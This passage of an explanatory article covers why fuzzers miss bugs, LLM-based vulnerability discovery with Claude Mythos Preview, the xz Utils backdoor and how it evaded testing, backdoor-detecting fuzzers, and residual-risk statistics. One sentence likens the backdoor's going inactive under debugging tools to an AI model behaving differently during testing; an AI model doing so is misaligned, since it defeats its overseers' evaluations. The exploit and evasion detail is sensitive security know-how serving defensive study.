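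The 61.7% slightly overstates the effect of harness design, because two of the 21 branches led to placeholder code that can never run. The sample is also small, and it measures gaps in coverage rather than missed bugs. But better harnesses close such gaps. *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing ten of libpng's blockages raised its coverage from 39.29% to 51.67%. Analysing the blockages in libpng, iGraph and OpenSSL took the researchers more than 260 hours.

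### Parts tested separately

CVE-2021-43527, a flaw in Mozilla's encryption library NSS, exposed a separate weakness in harnesses for individual functions. To verify a signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer, which is enough for a 16,384-bit RSA key, far larger than anyone normally uses. NSS checked that the signature was the right length for the key, but not that it fitted the buffer, so a certificate with a larger key could overwrite the memory that followed. The original code dated from 2003, and a reorganisation in 2012 made it exploitable. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical, though it did not affect Firefox.

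After finding the flaw in NSS, Tavis Ormandy tried to work out why nobody had found it earlier. Ormandy (2021) doesn't blame neglect. Mozilla fuzzed NSS, Google maintained separate fuzzers for it until 2015, and it was among the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Coverity had scanned it since 2008. The flaw was a textbook buffer overflow, which AddressSanitizer detects easily.

No harness both varied a certificate and verified its signature. One decoded many kinds of malformed keys and certificates but discarded the results. Others, such as the harness for TLS servers, ran the verification code, but with fixed certificates, because they were testing the TLS messages. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all these harnesses into one report, which made the vulnerable code look thoroughly tested. Ormandy recommends reporting coverage for each harness separately and passing decoded objects to the functions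 that normally use them.

He also criticises a limit of 10,000 bytes on the fuzzers' inputs. That limit may not have mattered for this bug, because the key and signature in his demonstration take about 2,076 bytes each, so a certificate containing both would easily fit. Size limits matter more for CVE-2022-40303 in the XML library libxml2, which takes an input of more than 2 GB to trigger. GitHub notes that AFL limits inputs to 1 MB because large inputs take longer to run.

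Fuzzers miss other bugs because they take too long to trigger. Backhouse found one in the PDF library Poppler that occurs only when a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero, and his demonstration took 12 hours. A fuzzer usually allows each input well under a second.

### Code that ran without failing

CVE-2023-4863, in Google's image library libwebp, was harder for fuzzers to find than any of these. Attackers were already exploiting it when Apple reported it in September 2023, and according to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, it was probably the flaw used to install Pegasus spyware on an iPhone. OSS-Fuzz had run the faulty code extensively. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* reports that two of libwebp's seven harnesses could trigger the crash when given the right file.

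A losslessly compressed WebP picture contains the information for building five lookup tables, which libwebp uses to decode the pixels. In the case SRLabs examined, libwebp reserves one buffer with exactly enough room for the largest valid tables:

654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries

An attacker can overflow the buffer by supplying four valid tables of the maximum size and then an invalid fifth table with, for example, 414 entries. libwebp writes the fifth table into memory before it finishes checking that the table is valid. If the first four tables are too small, the invalid one still fits, and libwebp rejects the image without harm.

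A file that comes closer to filling the buffer triggers the same code as one that leaves it half empty, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it, just as AFL didn't keep a nearly correct four-byte marker. SRLabs estimates that a fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without feedback on partial progress. Twenty bytes can take about 10⁴⁸ values. The search is somewhat easier than that number suggests because many different files trigger the bug, but it is still hopeless.

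AFL++'s lead developer tested this for SRLabs by running many differently configured copies of the fuzzer on the vulnerable version. He had them track only functions on the way to the bug, which nobody could have known to do before the disclosure. They found nothing in three days. When he added a seed that already contained two-thirds of the necessary tables, the fuzzer still took about 40 hours to find the bug. The first version of his article had reported success, but he later discovered that a partly corrupted file had accidentally ended up among the seeds. Zalewski had warned about this kind of unnoticed help after Böck's Heartbleed experiment.

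After fixing the bug, Google also released a new harness for the table-building code. Isosceles tried it briefly, and it didn't find the bug either. Isosceles suspects that whoever discovered the flaw read the code and asked why libwebp never checked the buffer's size.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many video services and players use. The H.264 video format divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups them into slices. FFmpeg records each block's slice number in a table of 16-bit entries, which it first sets to 65,535 to mean "no slice". But the slice counter is a 32-bit number, and FFmpeg doesn't limit how high it can go. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats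 an empty position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its buffer.

The mistaken use of 65,535 began in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker would probably find it hard to do more than crash the program.

Real video has only a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer could add more, but it would get little feedback favoring still higher counts. AFL, for example, groups all counts of 128 or more together, so it doesn't register a frame with 60,000 slices as progress over one with 200. Even at five bytes per slice, the file would also exceed 300,000 bytes, and AFL favors short inputs.

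*Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's own announcement of the find, reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. It does not explain where the number comes from, and the number is less impressive than it sounds. A 640 by 480 frame has 1,200 blocks, so if the line runs once per block, about 4,200 frames are enough to reach five million runs. Still, a coverage report would show the line as thoroughly tested after that many runs, even though the condition that makes it fail had never occurred.

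### Guiding fuzzers by more than new code

Fuzzers can look for signs of progress other than new code. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure, although it divides by zero if one field is exactly 4,312. GitHub proposes dividing the field's possible values into ranges and treating each new range like new code. If someone had done this with FFmpeg's slice counter, a fuzzer might have kept files with more and more slices until the count reached 65,536. But tracking every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so a person has to choose the important ones. It is hard to see why anyone would have chosen that counter before the bug was known.

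Ormandy's fuzzer recorded which functions had called one another. One command might call a copying function with a safe length, while another lets the user call it with any length. Once a fuzzer has tried the safe command, the copying function counts as covered, so the fuzzer may discard the input that could cause an overflow. Recording the chain of calls lets the fuzzer tell the two commands' calls apart. Ormandy doubted that finding the NSS bug proved the idea's value, because he thought even a rudimentary fuzzer could have found it.

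Wang (2024) modified libFuzzer to detect when a program reads constant data it has not read before, and found 28 previously unknown bugs in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed well. Schiller (2026) describes "input shadowing", a side effect of keeping only inputs that show something new, and reports that a much simpler change, restarting the fuzzer periodically, improves its search and finds more bugs.

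None of this would likely expose the libwebp flaw. AFL++'s lead developer thinks symbolic execution would also fail, and that probably only a formal proof of memory safety would have revealed it.

### A language model that reads code

Anthropic announced the FFmpeg flaw on 7 April 2026, together with a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found both. Carlini and colleagues describe the procedure:

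1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet gets a 5.
2. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest rated. Each has the source code and a working copy of the program, isolated from the internet, and a short prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
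3. A copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, using a debugger or adding extra checks if necessary, and tries again if it was wrong.
5. It reports either that it found no bug or how to reproduce the one it found.
6. Another copy judges whether the reported bug is real and important.

The model could find the FFmpeg bug without trial and error. Anyone who notices that 65,535 means "no slice" and that nothing limits the slice counter can work out which frame would trigger the bug, then write a program to produce it. The search still depended on an oracle, AddressSanitizer, to confirm the memory errors. Carlini and colleagues had not yet encountered a false positive in FFmpeg.

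The people running the search asked for security vulnerabilities without saying where to look or describing a particular flaw. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because those are easy to confirm. Both bugs were therefore kinds of failure that people already knew about.

The OpenBSD flaw, in code from 1998, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The code handles TCP acknowledgements, which a receiver sends to confirm which data has arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in that data. It checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start, which was normally harmless. TCP numbers the data with 32-bit values that eventually wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD's method of comparing two values works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. If an attacker chooses a start about that far away, OpenBSD's comparisons place it both before a gap and after all the data acknowledged so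 far. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes.

A reviewer who saw the missing check might reasonably have dismissed it, because the crash requires a number to meet two conditions that seem incompatible. Carlini and colleagues don't say how much this code had been fuzzed, so the bug is better evidence of what human reviewers can miss than of what fuzzers can miss.

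Anthropic ran the procedure on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen bugs besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. The developers had fixed three of them by the time of the announcement.

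Anthropic also tested its models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful across tiers 3 and 4 | | 10 |

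The 595 lower-tier crashes are about one per 12 entry points, in projects already in OSS-Fuzz. The number of vulnerabilities may be lower, because a basic crash may be harmless and several entry points may lead to the same bug. Anthropic doesn't report what a fuzzer would have found with the same money. The ten cases of complete control are more impressive because the targets were fully patched.

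### Rediscovering the bugs

After the announcement, several researchers and toolmakers showed that other language models could also find the FFmpeg bug. This is good evidence that finding it did not require Mythos Preview's level of ability, but the bug's location and cause were already public when they looked for it. One developer's tool first missed the connection between the counter and the reserved value, and identified the pattern only after the developer refined its rules.

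In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested smaller models on two of Anthropic's other examples by giving them the relevant piece of code. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a few characters of text), recognised a buffer overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing code. Only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, and Anthropic sells models.

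*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that selecting the code had already made the bugs much easier to find, and that the OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round. It also describes a stricter test by the security company Semgrep, which gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files but no such hint. None found either bug. Small models also raised false alarms. When Fort tried six of them three times each on the corrected FreeBSD code, only one recognised the code as safe every time.

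AISLE later answered part of this criticism in *System Over Model*, which reports that small models scanning a whole codebase, without hand-picked excerpts, repeatedly found the FreeBSD bug and discovered new ones that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. However, the FreeBSD bug is much simpler than the OpenBSD one. Together these tests suggest that cheap models can find many of the simpler flaws if a good system directs them, and that Mythos Preview had a real advantage on the subtler ones.

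That advantage varied by project. The same essay reports that a Mythos Preview scan of curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, found one low-severity vulnerability. In Firefox, the model found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April 2026.

Some of Mythos Preview's success may also have come from ordinary fuzzing. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7* credits the model with finding a serious memory error in an FFmpeg audio decoder, which came to light when a fuzzing harness crashed. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the crash, and the original report contained no analysis of its cause. FFmpeg's developers fixed the error by adding one condition to an existing check. This single record doesn't show how many of the model's other finds came from harnesses.

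## The xz Utils backdoor, a flaw hidden on purpose

Apart from the flaws DARPA planted for its contests, the ones described so far were accidents. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found one that somebody had deliberately hidden in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used throughout Linux. It was a backdoor that let anyone with the right cryptographic key run commands on affected servers without logging in. OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing XZ Utils when the backdoor was added.

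### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years as an unpaid hobby, mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a first patch, which was harmless. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces what followed. In 2022, messages posted to the project's mailing list under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release.

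Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 changes to the project and found only eight malicious ones by Tan. Tan mostly worked on documentation and translations, and also reviewed other people's code competently. Anyone who judged Tan by this record would have had little reason for suspicion.

### From test files to remote login

The target was sshd, the OpenSSH server program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, which starts and stops services. The systemd library loaded liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils, so code in liblzma could run inside sshd.

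Anyone reading the project's files would have noticed openly malicious code. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, explains how Tan avoided that:

1. On 23 February 2024, Tan added some test files. A compression library needs such files, including corrupt ones, and the project's notes already explained that people had made many of them by hand, so there was no source code to read. Two of the new files contained the backdoor in scrambled form.
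2. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. The release archive included a malicious build script that was not in the project's public repository. Release archives often contain extra build files, so this was not suspicious in itself.
3. When someone compiled the archive, the script unscrambled one test file into a second script, which extracted a third from the other test file.
4. The third script checked its surroundings. It continued only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux, with the gcc compiler, in a build of a Debian or RPM package, and with a feature called ifunc switched on. It then added the backdoor to liblzma.

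Ifunc lets a library contain several versions of a function and choose the best one for the processor when a program starts. XZ Utils used it to choose a fast way of calculating checksums. This choice happens early, while the program's table of function addresses can still be changed, which let the backdoor replace the function sshd calls to check a client's RSA signature. If a client's certificate contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, the backdoor ran the command. Otherwise, the login apparently continued as usual.

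Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*, states that Tan created and signed the archives of both affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

### The request to OSS-Fuzz

In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Tan became the main contact for XZ Utils at OSS-Fuzz. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied the patches that introduced ifunc. On 7 July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ Utils without ifunc, saying that it was incompatible with AddressSanitizer.

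This was pull request 10667. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automatic check identified Tan as a contact with a history of contributions and labelled the request "ready to merge", and that OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it. Jonathan Metzman, a Google security engineer, later commented that the approval was automatic because Tan was a maintainer, and that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

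The fuzzed builds therefore lacked ifunc, which the backdoor would need seven months later. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, suspects that ifunc served as a "covert flag". On this theory, ifunc's technical problems gave Tan an excuse to have it switched off for fuzzing, and the build script then did not install the backdoor where ifunc was absent. Leininger (2024), replying in the same discussion, liked the idea but called it a "conspiracy theory".

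Tan's later conduct makes the theory plausible, as does the timing of the request to OSS-Fuzz, which came two weeks after the ifunc patches. Jansen also reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the second backdoored version. But Przymus and Durieux could not tell whether the ifunc patches were part of the attack, and Cox says the request may well have been innocuous on its own. Lins and colleagues accept that OSS-Fuzz had a real compatibility problem with ifunc. Others also disabled ifunc for ordinary reasons. Fedora's *xz-5.6.0-3.fc41* (2024) records that Richard W.M. Jones did so on 4 March 2024 to work around a bug. Because the build script stops when ifunc is off, that version of the package should have been free of the backdoor, although nobody at Fedora yet knew the backdoor existed.

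Any one of three differences would have kept the backdoor out of the fuzzed builds without the request. OSS-Fuzz normally builds from a project's repository, which never contained the malicious build script. OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a report on how OSS-Fuzz tests XZ Utils, shows a build made with the compiler clang, whereas the script requires gcc. The script also requires a Debian or RPM package build, which a fuzzing build is not.

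Tan may not have settled those details by July 2023, or may have wanted several safeguards. Tan may also have only wanted to keep ifunc in the project, since repeated sanitizer errors might have led Collin to remove it altogether. Tan made the request and the backdoor later depended on ifunc, but Tan's reason for the request can only be inferred.

### Would fuzzing the full build have found it?

Even if OSS-Fuzz had compiled the release archive exactly as Debian did, with ifunc on, it could have sent liblzma damaged archives for years without triggering the backdoor. By May 2026 XZ Utils had four harnesses, one that compresses data and three that decompress it, and none of them logs in to a server. Freund found that the backdoor became active only if the running program was `/usr/sbin/sshd`, so in a harness it would have started, failed that check and done nothing more.

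Finding the backdoor by fuzzing sshd itself would have been harder, because triggering it required a valid signature and the fuzzer would not have had the attacker's private key. Cryptographers design signatures to prevent forgery by trial and error, and coverage feedback would have helped no more than it did with the four-byte marker. Even a correct guess would have run a command without necessarily crashing anything, so the fuzzer would also have needed an oracle like the one Zalewski used for Bash, which checked for new files and processes.

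The backdoor itself contained a bug that, without any special input, caused crashes in some configurations and errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program's use of memory. Fuzzing a full build under Valgrind might have revealed these errors on the first run, but starting the program without fuzzing it might have revealed them too.

On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions saw the memory checker's warnings in the function through which the backdoor gained control. Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a diversion. The next day Tan replaced the two test files with corrected ones, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The people who saw the warnings had no reason to distrust the maintainer's explanation.

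An accidental flaw can be as hard to trigger as this backdoor. OpenSSL's squaring error affected one input in 2¹²⁸, but no one had made it that rare to defeat testing. Someone who plants a backdoor can make the trigger as rare as they like, keep the software working normally on every other input, and change the design if a test might expose it. This backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, much as an AI model might behave differently during testing. Fuzzing's success with accidental flaws is therefore a poor guide to how well it can find flaws hidden by someone who knows how fuzzers work.

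An attacker can also plant an ordinary-looking bug, sometimes called a bugdoor, and later claim it was a mistake. Fuzzers have a better chance of finding these bugs because many cause the kinds of failure that fuzzers usually detect. In November 2021, Tan replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one in another project, libarchive, and its developers accepted the change. Lins and colleagues could not establish whether the change was related to the XZ Utils attack.

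### Half a second

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes finding the backdoor after noticing two odd symptoms over several weeks on a test version of Debian. Valgrind gave errors involving liblzma, and remote logins used a lot of processor time. A login attempt with a nonexistent username took about 0.3 seconds with the normal library and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. The backdoor spent the extra time searching the program's memory for the names and addresses of functions.

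Freund, who is not a security researcher, recorded which instructions sshd ran with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for where the two recordings diverged. This led Freund to the altered functions in liblzma. Freund first assumed someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the malicious code came from the XZ project itself. Freund told Debian on 28 March and published the findings the next day.

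The Intercept (2024) credits Freund with averting a large-scale security catastrophe. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no attack that used the backdoor.

Freund did not initially suspect a backdoor in XZ Utils, but he needed some knowledge of normal login times to see that 0.8 seconds was strange, and a lot of technical skill to find out why. Most testers would not count a half-second delay as a failure, and a rule that did would raise many false alarms on busy machines. Freund also had two symptoms that pointed to the same library, which made an innocent explanation less likely.

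This is encouraging, but a single discovery can't show how often people notice such things. Nobody can count the backdoors that caused no visible symptoms, and other people had seen the Valgrind errors without finding the cause. Przymus and Durieux put the discovery partly down to luck. Meanwhile, systemd's developers had accepted a change on 5 March, apparently for unrelated reasons, to stop loading liblzma. This would have closed this route into sshd once distributions adopted it. Cox relays security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that the prospect of this change made the attacker hurry. If so, haste may explain some of the mistakes Freund noticed.

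### Fuzzing for backdoors

Freund compared one program's behavior under two sets of conditions. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) use a related comparison to search for backdoors automatically. Their tool, also called ROSA, combines AFL++ with an oracle based on system calls. A program has to make these calls to open files or start other programs, so a backdoor that does anything useful outside the program will normally make some too.

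One of their examples is sudo, a Linux command that lets a user run programs with another user's privileges. They added a backdoor that accepts the password `let_me_in` for any account. Any other wrong password makes sudo print an error message, but this one makes it start the requested program. Sudo handles both passwords in much the same way until then, but the two results involve different system calls.

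ROSA looks for such differences in two phases:

1. It fuzzes the program for one minute and stores inputs that took different paths through the code. It treats their behaviour as normal.
2. It fuzzes the program for much longer. For each new input, it finds the stored input whose path through the code was most similar and compares the kinds of system call the two produced. It reports any difference for a person to examine.

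ROSA uses metamorphic testing, as Orion does when it compares altered C programs. It relies on the assumption that inputs a program handles in nearly the same way should have the same kinds of effect, so users do not need to describe the backdoor or its trigger.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from routers and server software, and ten were artificial. Someone who had not worked on ROSA added most of the artificial ones to existing programs. The researchers ran each eight-hour test ten times. The table shows some of the results.

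| Program | Trigger | Runs that found it | Average reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| vsFTPd, a file server | a username containing ":)" | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| ProFTPD, a file server | a secret command | 6 of 10 | 8 |
| sudo | a fixed password | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| SQLite | a secret SQL keyword | 10 of 10 | 26 |
| Belkin router, ordinary seeds | a secret web address | 0 of 10 | 4 |
| Belkin router, tailored seeds | a secret web address | 7 of 10 | 5 |

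Including the second set of runs on the Belkin router, ROSA succeeded in 156 of 180 runs (87%) and found each of the 17 backdoors at least once. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average. A person would have to examine about seven reports per program, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious text in a program without running it, found only four of the 17.

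In all 24 failed runs, AFL++ never produced the trigger. In the other runs, whenever it did, the oracle recognised the backdoor. AFL++ could also hit a backdoor in the first minute, leading ROSA to treat it as normal. This happened in about 6% of runs but never prevented a detection.

These results are impressive, but many of the triggers were fixed words or values, which AFL++ can guess piece by piece. An attacker could prevent this by storing only a hash of the password, which takes a few lines of code. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that hashing and cryptography defeat the fuzzer, but they argue that ROSA would still force attackers to build more complicated backdoors, which people are more likely to notice.

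Kokkonis and colleagues left XZ Utils out of the tests because of its signature check. ROSA's oracle would probably have detected the backdoor once it was triggered, since running an attacker's command requires system calls that a refused login does not. But only someone with the private key could have supplied the input to trigger it. They suggest combining ROSA with static analysis to find suspicious obstacles in the code, which would include a check for one person's signature hidden in a compression library.

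## Estimating what a fuzzing campaign has not found

In 24 of ROSA's runs, the fuzzer spent eight hours without hitting the backdoor, and the results looked much as they would have for a clean program. When any fuzzing campaign finds nothing, the program may have few bugs left, or it may have bugs that the fuzzer cannot reach. Statistical methods can help estimate what remains, but only under assumptions that most modern fuzzers break.

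### What a million quiet runs prove

If a fuzzer generates each input independently and in the same way, and a fraction *p* of its inputs cause a failure, the chance that *n* inputs in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so if *n* inputs have caused no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, after a million inputs without a failure, the upper bound is about three in a million.

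A program can satisfy the bound and still have a serious bug, because the bound limits only how often such inputs fail. OSS-Fuzz processed ten trillion inputs a day in 2017, and that many runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 3.3 trillion. OpenSSL's squaring error affected one input in 2¹²⁸, which is far below that rate. The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source. Testing a million pictures of ordinary sizes provides almost no evidence about how a program handles pictures with enormous widths and heights.

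A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks the assumption of independence, because what it tries next depends on what it has already found. For example, the four-byte marker could be extended to eight bytes, which a program checks one at a time before it crashes. If AFL starts with all eight wrong and changes one per run, its first run can't cause the crash. Each byte takes about 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries, so AFL will typically have seven of them right after about 14,300 runs without a crash. The 3/*n* bound then puts the failure rate below about one in 4,800, but if AFL mutates its newest input, the chance that the next run crashes the program has risen from zero to one in 2,048.

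### Fuzzing as a search for new species

Crashes are too rare to be a good measure of progress, so *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) counts new behaviours instead. The method comes from ecologists, who can trap only a sample of the insects in a rainforest and have to estimate how many species they missed. In Böhme's model, each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Nearly all the useful evidence about the missing species comes from those that turned up only once or twice.

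Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out the basic estimate during the Second World War, when Turing was breaking Enigma codes. Let *n* be the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ the number of paths that exactly one input took. Now shuffle the inputs into a random order and look at the last one. It adds a new path only if no other input took the same path, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs. Each input is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one adds something new is

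*f*₁ / *n*.

The algebra gives the same answer. If the fuzzer takes path *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of paths seen exactly once is the sum of *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all paths. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that an input takes a path that none of the previous *n* − 1 inputs took. For large *n*, the next input has almost the same probability of taking a new path.

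If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen 50 paths exactly once each, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer should find a new path in about 20 seconds.

The estimate also gives an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input triggers a bug when none has done so yet. Triggering a first bug would be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general.

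Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, the JPEG library, which he fuzzed for a week with AFL and AddressSanitizer without a crash.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
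| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

AFL displays the time since it last found a new path. In Böhme's test, anyone relying on that figure would have thought the fuzzer was making better progress after 24 hours than after 12. The Good-Turing estimate correctly indicated the opposite. An estimate based on the last discovery could change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

For crashes alone, the 3/*n* bound looks stronger. After 12 hours, it would put the crash rate below one in 21 million. But the bound relies on the fuzzer continuing to draw the same kinds of inputs, and a fuzzer that finds a new path every minute or two is still changing the kinds of inputs it draws.

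A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever find. It adds *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number found so far, where *f*₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, *f*₂ was 70 and the estimate was about 6,400 paths. After 24 hours, *f*₂ was 42 and the estimate fell to about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the second estimate was too low even though it used more data.

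### When the search changes its own odds

Böhme knew that AFL's feedback violated his model's assumptions. He expected the effect to fade as discoveries slowed, and his tests on six programs seemed to support this. But three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to fuzz orders of magnitude longer before the real risk is that low.

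They call the cause adaptive bias. Whenever the fuzzer adds an input to its corpus, it becomes more likely to generate similar inputs and to find any bugs they trigger. The eight-byte marker is an extreme case of this.

Two kinds of correction have been proposed. Reset counts only paths seen once since a recent addition to the corpus, because the odds of reaching each path stay fixed between additions. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each input in the corpus and weights each estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses that input to mutate.

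For example, an old input might have produced two paths seen once in 100,000 mutations, and a new one five in only 1,000. Pooling them gives seven in 101,000, or one in 14,400. If the fuzzer now chooses the old input 90% of the time and the new one 10%, Mean Local gives

0.9 × 2/100,000 + 0.1 × 5/1,000 = 0.000518,

or about one in 1,900. The pooled figure is too low because it gives little weight to the new input, where most discoveries are now happening.

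The 2021 tests favoured Mean Local, but neither correction did well in a later comparison on eight programs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Reset's estimates were typically at least 100 times too low on every program, while Mean Local's were typically between 13 and 740 times too high, depending on the program. Overestimating is safer because it wastes computing time instead of giving false reassurance, but an estimate that far off is little help in deciding when to stop.

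### One run, a thousand new pieces of code

Lee and Böhme were mainly concerned with a separate error that affects even fuzzers without feedback. Many tools count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single run can cover many new blocks. In their example, the 100th run enters a part of the program that no earlier run reached, and the number of blocks seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

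They solve this by counting the runs that contain at least one such block. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 0.03. They adapted this from a method devised for Chinese poetry, in which several rare characters often appear in the same line.

The researchers tested the new method using AFL++ with coverage guidance switched off. They fuzzed each of the eight programs 20 times, for 48 hours each time, so that they could check earlier estimates against later discoveries. The new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. For the font library FreeType, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about 93 minutes. A fuzzer set to stop at that level would have stopped after 92 minutes using the new method's estimate, and after 355 minutes using Good-Turing's.

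With coverage guidance switched on, a version of Mean Local that used the new count was more accurate than the original, but the improvement varied greatly. Its estimates were about twice the true value on SQLite and still typically more than 40 times too high on three other programs.

Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs that could be found in a day. The new method overstated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most newly reached code doesn't contain one. Its estimates were still much more accurate than Good-Turing's, but a tester can't treat either method's estimate as the probability of finding a bug.

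Other researchers are checking whether estimates become trustworthy late in a campaign. One proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code seen once equals the number seen twice, when feedback should no longer matter much. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before collecting their results. They will compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and use generated programs in which every part is known to be reachable. They note that adaptive bias may not shrink steadily and could level off or grow again.

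### The price of the next bug

Even a perfect estimate of the remaining risk wouldn't make the remaining bugs easy to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined what a tester gains by adding machines. They ran libFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities from a Google test set. They also ran AFL on six more programs, usually for four days. The experiments took more than four years of processor time.

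The researchers simulated additional machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, assuming that if one machine found a bug after six hours, two would find it after three. With 512 simulated machines, the time to find the same vulnerabilities in the test set fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute, but this speedup follows directly from the assumption. Their actual measurements showed how quickly the rate of new finds falls as a fuzzer keeps running. In the libFuzzer tests, each doubling of the machines, or of the time, added a roughly constant number of new bugs. Finding new bugs at a steady rate therefore requires exponentially more computing.

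The reason is that some bugs are far harder to hit than others. In the table below, one machine takes an average of one day to find the easiest bug, two days for the next, four for the one after that, and so on. For simplicity, the table shows each bug as found at its average time.

| Machines | Time to find the easiest bug | Bugs found within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 2 |
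| 4 | 6 hours | 3 |
| 32 | 45 minutes | 6 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | 11 |

The pattern depends on bugs varying widely in how hard they are to hit. If only one bug remained, or if all the remaining bugs were equally hard to hit, doubling the number of machines would nearly double the chance of finding one.

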